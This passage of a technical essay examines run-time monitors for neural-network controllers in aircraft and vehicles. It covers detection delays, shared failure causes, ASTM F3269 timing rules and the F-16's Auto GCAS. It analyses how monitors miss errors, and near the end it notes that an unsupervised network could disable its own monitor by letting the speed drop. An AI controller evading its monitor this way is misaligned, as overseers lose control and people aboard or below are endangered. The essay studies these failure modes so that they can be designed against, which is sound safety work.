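He and Schumann (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components*, give four to five minutes as the expected time to reach the end of the runway. Requiring two frames would cause a needless stop in almost a quarter of runs that long, while requiring three would reduce this to fewer than 1 in 300. Requiring more frames delays detection, however, and the three-frame rule has no finite worst-case delay because the detector could miss one frame in every three indefinitely. If the latency budget allows 1 s for detection, the three-frame rule exceeds it in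 0.5% of cases, so the safety guarantee is only probabilistic.

The table's figures are optimistic because real frames aren't independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a shadow that triggers a false flag in one will probably do so in the next. Waiting for three frames then adds delay without removing the false alarm. Similarly, a detector that misses a misleading pattern in one frame may keep missing it for as long as the pattern is in view.

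Some published rules wait much longer than three frames. One example rule, from He and Schumann, tolerates heading estimates outside ±10° if they last less than 2 s and occur at most three times in 20 s. Another, from He and colleagues, raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than 10 s. If an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s is really pointing 10° off the line, it moves 1.7 m sideways in 2 s and 8.7 m in 10 s. The aircraft in the earlier example would leave the pavement during the longer wait. Both rules also depend on the network's own output, so neither detects a wrong heading that looks normal.

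### How independent the monitors are

The usual reply to the objection is to give the monitor its own sensors. If the vision and GPS monitors each miss 1% of errors, and their failures are independent, both miss one error in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so improving either monitor separately barely reduces it.

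The computer vision monitor doesn't share the network's training, but it also depends on the centreline being visible. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured centreline markings among the causes that can lead an aircraft off the side of a runway. Snow or worn paint could cause the network and the monitor to fail together, even if they used different cameras.

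The resets can also pass an error from one monitor to another. Suppose the vision monitor mistakes a tar seam 3 m to the right for the centreline, and its estimate resets the GPS position. If GPS then fails, the inertial monitor starts from the same wrong position, so all three monitors share the error even though they use different sensors. Choosing the most confident estimate doesn't help, because the algorithm may assign as much confidence to the seam as to the line.

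A plausibility test could block many bad resets. If the GPS estimate drifts by at most 0.05 m/s and the last reset was 10 s ago, drift can account for at most 0.5 m, so the monitor could reject a 3 m correction and slow the aircraft. The test would still miss a vision error that grows gradually or is present at the first reset.

### Bounding the error in the estimate

A monitor can calculate a range that must contain the true state, rather than a single estimate. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) does this with an interval observer, which updates a lower and an upper limit as each measurement arrives. The limits allow for disturbances and sensor noise, and the observer predicts the range one step ahead. The monitor can then act when any state in the range would be unsafe. Lan tested the method in simulation on a numerical example and an adaptive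 cruise control system.

The range is sure to contain the true position only if noise and disturbances stay within the assumed limits. If the designers allow for 1 m of error in a position reading and a tar seam causes an error of 3 m, the true position can lie outside the range. Such an error sometimes makes the measurements contradict the model, and Lan suggests using the observer to detect sensor faults. However, an error that changes slowly may not cause a contradiction.

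Nobody can derive a camera network's maximum error from the physics of the lens. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction, the method behind the spacecraft's deadline, to simulated taxiing. Here the method uses past estimation errors to give a range for the true position instead of a time limit. A 95% range still misses the true position in one frame out of 20 on average, or about once every two seconds at ten frames a second. The misses may also come in long runs. If the past errors came only from morning images, the stated probability doesn't apply at 16:00.

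### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector for unfamiliar inputs doesn't need to know the aircraft's position. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set limit. For the Collins networks, it could flag unfamiliar lighting before the aircraft has moved off the line.

The choice of limit affects the delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors in reinforcement learning, measures detection delay as the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. For one detector, the limit was the highest score on familiar validation data. Many anomalous inputs scored higher than their normal counterparts but stayed below this limit until late in the run, so the alarm came late even though the scores separated the two. The benchmark therefore recommends judging a detector by its alarm times as well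 as by how well it ranks anomalous inputs above normal ones.

Its delays are averages over 20 runs per type of anomaly, but a latency budget needs maximum delays. Delays from reinforcement-learning tasks also don't apply to an aircraft's camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies run-time monitors to landing by camera, which is closer to taxiing by camera. Cofer reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay for the taxiing design, so its performance can't be compared with a latency budget.

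A network may also handle an unfamiliar image well, such as one with an unusual cloud, and stopping for it would be a false alarm. The opposite case, in which the image looks normal but the estimate is wrong, is more dangerous. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the network has not picked up the features it needs. It notes that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the network's internal picture of the situation as well as its input and output. The proposed monitor checks whether the features the network normally relies on are present inside it, and discards the estimate if they are missing. An estimate could pass this test and still be wrong, for instance if the network finds a clear line that isn't the centreline.

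### Monitoring the assumptions

Designers can also state the assumptions behind the position estimate and check them during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that a perception component specify the sensor quality, delay and conditions it requires, and report its status as unknown or degraded when those requirements aren't met. A monitor could then order a halt while the last good position still leaves enough room to stop. These checks cover only the assumptions that designers have stated and can measure.

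Verification can supply some of the conditions a monitor checks. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) replaces the network with a simple abstraction and derives conditions on the network's outputs that would keep the whole system safe. The monitor then checks the real outputs against those conditions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet with a simplified, step-by-step model of the aircraft.

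A sequence of outputs can be suspicious even if each one looks normal. If the network reports for several seconds that the aircraft is left of the line, the controller keeps steering right, and a model of the aircraft's motion can show that the aircraft must have crossed the line. The monitor can do this check without a camera, but it needs an accurate model and a known starting position. The gradual error from the setting sun would be hard to catch this way. At 5 m/s, a heading 1° off carries the aircraft 5.2 m sideways in a minute, so the model would have to predict the heading to well within 1° for that long, despite crosswinds and uneven tyres.

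## What the aviation standard requires, and the collision avoidance system it uses as an example

A company that wants to fly a neural network under a monitor has to persuade an aviation authority that the monitor will act in time. The industry's agreed method is set out in ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard covers run-time assurance for any function that engineers have not developed to the usual aviation standards. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may also apply to crewed ones.

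The standard calls the neural controller a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". It also requires an "input manager", which checks data before the monitor or the backup uses it. One of the input manager's checks compares measurements with a known model of how the aircraft behaves. In the taxiing example, a check of this kind rejected an implausible 3 m correction.

### Two limits and four scenarios

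The standard defines two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, is the edge of the safe set. Crossing it counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if nothing is damaged. The inner limit is the trigger threshold. The aircraft is in the "nominal region" inside the threshold and in the "recovery region" between the two limits.

Suppose a drone must stay above 100 m, and its monitor triggers at 150 m. The standard's four scenarios then look like this.

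| Scenario | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | The drone stays above 150 m | The network keeps control |
| b | It sinks to 140 m and the backup climbs back above 150 m | The network regains control |
| c | It sinks to 120 m and the backup can hold that height but not climb | The backup keeps control, and the drone is safe |
| d | It sinks below 100 m despite the backup | The system has failed |

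The recovery region can include states from which the backup cannot recover. In the wall example, the car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. If the outer limit is the wall itself, a car 5 m away is still in the recovery region, although it cannot stop in time. The standard has no name for the edge of the recoverable set, but it requires designers to place the threshold so that the backup keeps the system within the outer limit. If they calculate the threshold correctly, the backup takes over while the system is still in the recoverable set.

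In scenario b, the network regains control at the same threshold where it lost it, which makes rapid switching more likely. A gap between the two thresholds would prevent this. ASTM recommends that designers prevent frequent switching ("should") but does not require it ("shall").

### Where the network may fly

Before setting a threshold, designers have to work out where the system can protect the aircraft at all. For each recovery function $i$, they find the set $D_{RF_i}$ of operating points where they can assure in advance that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor $j$, they find the set $D_{M_j}$ of points where they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is

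$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

so every covered point needs at least one monitor and at least one recovery function. Designers must ensure that the system operates only inside this region.

A drone might have a parachute that needs 60 m of height, an automatic landing mode that copes with winds up to 10 m/s, and a monitor that relies on GPS. At 40 m in a 12 m/s wind, neither backup is assured to work. Under a bridge there may be no GPS, so the monitor isn't assured to work either. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other contributors to the standard, gives designers two options for such gaps: develop another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation in those conditions.

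The formula has two weaknesses. It pools all the monitors and all the backups, so a point could qualify because one monitor detects navigation errors there and one backup handles engine trouble. Nagarajan and colleagues word the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery function. The formula also omits time. If the drone is descending at 10 m/s and the parachute takes half a second to deploy after the threshold is crossed, a trigger at 60 m is 5 m too low. The timing requirements must supply this margin.

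### Counting the time

Requirement RTAS-003 obliges designers to quantify and address the effect of latency on every component, from sensor input through detection to the completed recovery. RTAS-008 obliges them to define the trigger threshold and describes the recovery process whose timing they must consider. It may include the time to

- determine that the aircraft has crossed the threshold,
- select a recovery function,
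- initialise it,
- switch to it,
- carry out the recovery, and
- return inside the threshold, when that is possible.

The 2017 edition was more specific. A marked-up comparison (ASTM, 2021) includes the definitions the revision removed. "Response time" was the sum of three delays: processing the sensor data, reaching a decision, and getting the recovery function to start manoeuvring the aircraft. "Recovery time" also included the manoeuvre itself, until the aircraft was certain to stay within its limits. Designers had to calculate the last two parts of recovery time separately for each recovery function, because a parachute and a climb need different thresholds.

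For the braking car, the response time would include 30 ms of sensing, 20 ms of computing and 155 ms of switching and brake build-up, or 205 ms in total. The recovery would then take about another 2.1 s. The car's total delay was 305 ms because it also included a 100 ms wait for the next measurement. The response time and RTAS-003 both start from sensor input, so they exclude this wait. RTAS-008 includes it because it starts when the aircraft leaves the region inside the threshold. An engineer who allowed only for the delay covered by RTAS-003 could overlook a third of the car's delay.

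Neither edition sets a maximum latency, and no single limit would suit every machine. The half-metre pendulum has 39 ms between its threshold and the point of no return, while the artificial pancreas has minutes. The standard therefore prescribes a method, and designers have to use it to derive the limit for each machine.

Standards for a single function can be more specific. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) cites limits from DO-365, a standard for systems that let uncrewed aircraft detect and avoid other traffic. Such a system must confirm another aircraft's broadcast position with a second sensor before it manoeuvres automatically, and the two measurements may be at most 250 ms apart. The standard also gives the position errors that uncorrected delays cause at 600 knots, which are 77 m for a 250 ms delay in the aircraft's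 own position and 185 m for a 600 ms delay in the other aircraft's position.

DO-365 combines these two errors with four others by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total of 367 m. This is reasonable for independent errors that rarely peak together. If all six reached their limits in the same direction, the total would be 846 m. A guarantee that has to hold in every case, like the one for the braking car, would need the larger figure.

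F3269-21 similarly does not specify whether "quantify" means measuring a maximum or proving a worst-case execution time. The standard also excludes the integration of hardware and software from its scope and tells designers to consider it separately. SOTER's drones failed at this integration because the computer ran the backup too late.

### The equivalent interval for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, also limits delay but does not set one number for all systems. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than this interval.

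The comparison works well when the reaction removes the danger at once, such as cutting power to a motor. It works less well for braking, which takes time to stop the car. In the wall example, a fault that holds the car at full acceleration from 15 m away causes a collision after 1.32 s. Applying the brakes after 1 s meets that limit but doesn't prevent the collision, because the car is then 4 m from the wall at 12 m/s and needs 14.4 m to stop. Counting the reaction time until the car stops would wrongly rule out safe reactions, because a car whose brakes act after 0.3 s stops before the wall but takes 2.4 s to do so. For braking, engineers therefore need the latency budget, here 0.345 s, which allows for the braking distance.

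In ISO 26262, the time interval starts when a fault occurs, whereas in the Simplex argument it starts when a threshold is crossed, whatever the cause. A network can steer towards a wall because it misreads an unusual image, even when every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

### Networks and human backups in the appendices

The standard's appendices are examples, not requirements. One gives an implementation of the timing and latency requirement. Two others concern learning systems, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe both.

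The first is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A monitor and a recovery function limit what it can do, and the pilot, as a second backup, can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The second is the flight controller of an experimental aircraft that had flown for about two decades. The controller is built around a mathematical model of the aircraft, and a neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from that model. If the aircraft behaves incorrectly, a human safety pilot takes over, which Nagarajan and colleagues call the prevailing practice in flight tests of autonomous vehicles.

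This is real flight experience with a learned controller under supervision, but it gives little support to a latency guarantee because nobody can prove an upper limit on how long a person takes to notice a problem and react. In the 2017 edition, designers were told to include human response time in the recovery time, and they would have to estimate it cautiously. An aircraft flying at 30 m/s travels 60 m if the safety pilot takes two seconds to respond. The method is also harder to use when the aircraft is out of the pilot's sight, a case the appendix treats separately.

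In a third example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ends its flight if it crosses a virtual boundary, so it cannot continue over a populated area. The backup protects people on the ground but may sacrifice the aircraft.

### What regulators require of the monitor

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but following it does not certify an aircraft. According to the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions when ASTM developed it. ASTM expected the 2017 edition to become one of several acceptable ways to show compliance, and left each aviation authority to decide on its wider use. A specialist from the US Federal Aviation Administration contributed the learning autopilot example to an appendix, but this does not mean the agency approved the method.

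Torens and colleagues explain that in Europe, the requirements depend on what a failure would cause. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to D, for those whose failure would have minor effects. Run-time assurance can lower the level the neural controller has to meet, but the monitor must still meet the highest level the function requires. If a flight controller would normally need level A, engineers can develop the network to a lower level only if they build the monitor to level A.

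The assurance level also depends on the operation. EASA holds air taxis that carry passengers to the same standard as airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It grades drone operations by risk from I to VI. For operations graded IV, it has proposed assurance level C for functions whose failure would directly cause a loss of control of the operation.

This arrangement requires strong evidence about timing. The rover's safe domain ran under ordinary Linux, and the racing car's monitor missed some of its deadlines. The longest times observed in those experiments would be weak support for a level A claim.

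### A last-moment recovery for the F-16

The standard's first appendix uses ground collision avoidance as its example, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 s. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "recover" at 12,500 ft, 11,000 ft and 9,000 ft. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

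The aircraft was losing more than 900 ft per second on average, so a further delay of little more than three seconds would have used up that height. The instructor had detected the danger about four seconds before the system acted, but he could intervene only through the unconscious pilot, so his interception latency had no upper bound.

Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. It always flies the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, and hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Auto GCAS is an implicit Simplex monitor,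 as described in the first section, because it simulates the backup instead of looking up a stored region.

A simplified calculation shows what the prediction has to include. An aircraft dives at angle $\gamma$ and constant speed $v$ towards flat ground, then pulls up at $n$ times gravity. During the pull it loses a height of

$$\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

For a 45° dive at 200 m/s (about 390 knots), and with invented times for the first two stages, the recovery needs 613 m.

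| Stage | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger and switch | 0.3 s | 42 m |
| Roll to wings level | 2 s | 283 m |
| Pull up at 5 g | 3.9 s | 288 m |

Detection and switching are only a small part of the total. The aircraft loses almost as much height in the roll as in the pull, which is why RTAS-003 requires designers to keep counting until the recovery is complete.

### Too late or too early

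The braking car's monitor could always brake earlier to be safe. Auto GCAS has less freedom to intervene early, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would turn off a system that kept interrupting them. Its designers ranked their aims as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

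The designers defined an unnecessary activation using "time available", the time left until a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 s. An activation with less time available does not count as unnecessary, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

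The system therefore has a window between zero and 1.5 s. In the 45° dive, the aircraft loses 141 m of height per second, so the window is 212 m deep. Suppose errors in navigation and the terrain map can make the estimated height wrong by up to 50 m in either direction. The monitor must then trigger 50 m early in case the aircraft is lower than it seems. If the aircraft is 50 m higher than it seems, the recovery starts 100 m (0.7 s) early, still inside the window.

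In a 10° dive at the same speed, the aircraft loses only 35 m per second. The same 100 m now corresponds to 2.9 s, almost twice the limit, so a monitor that always acted in time would sometimes be a nuisance. More accurate data would solve this. Without it, the designers have to accept some extra risk or some extra interruptions. Auto GCAS lets the pilot make part of that choice by selecting either a normal mode or a "min" mode, which shrinks the buffers for low flying but gives less protection.

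### The service record

Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560 recoveries, at 95% confidence.

By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the Auto GCAS software. AFRL reported that it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later put the total at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying an aircraft that is under control into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving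 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026).

The rescues are strong evidence that a monitor can wait until the last moments, take control of a fast aircraft and save it. A success rate can't be calculated from them, because the counts leave out any emergencies in which the system should have acted but didn't. The 98% is AFRL's estimate of what the system can prevent, not a share of recorded emergencies.

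### From pilots to neural networks

Some of this experience should carry over to a neural controller. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, motion and performance, regardless of why the pilot is flying at the ground, and a network could put the aircraft into the same dive. Pilots may turn the system off if it activates unnecessarily too often. A network wouldn't, so designers could accept more unnecessary activations and trigger earlier.

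The trigger would probably have to be earlier for a network, because it can behave worse than an unconscious pilot. Suppose the aircraft in the 45° dive is upside down, and the network pulls 9 g towards the ground during the 0.3 s delay. The dive steepens to about 53°, and the recovery needs about 140 m more height than if the dive had continued at 45°, which is two thirds of the 212 m window. A badly disoriented pilot might do the same, but a guarantee that covers every possible command has to allow for it every time.

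A larger difference is that when Auto GCAS doesn't act, a usually competent pilot is still in charge. Its requirements forbid automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle to the airflow, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These limits are sensible with a pilot on board, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. If a network is flying alone, the same limits would leave the untrusted controller unsupervised, and it could disable its own monitor by letting the speed drop too far.

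Under the coverage rule, those conditions lie outside the region where Auto GCAS protects the aircraft. Designers would have to add another monitor and backup for those conditions, or keep the network from flying the aircraft in them, for example by having a pilot land it.

Shared equipment can create the same gap, because if a failed computer also supplies the monitor, the recovery manoeuvre never starts, however well it is timed. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, before it had fitted Auto GCAS to its fleet. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the loss on the missing system, because Auto GCAS needs data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. The air force later said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*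 (2026). The air force plans to fit Auto GCAS to all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028.

Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports the start of tests on F-16s that AI agents can fly. To learn from such flights whether a monitor is fast enough, engineers would need to know how much time was available at each takeover and the longest delay before the backup acted. A record of safe landings would provide neither figure, because the network might never have come close to the threshold.
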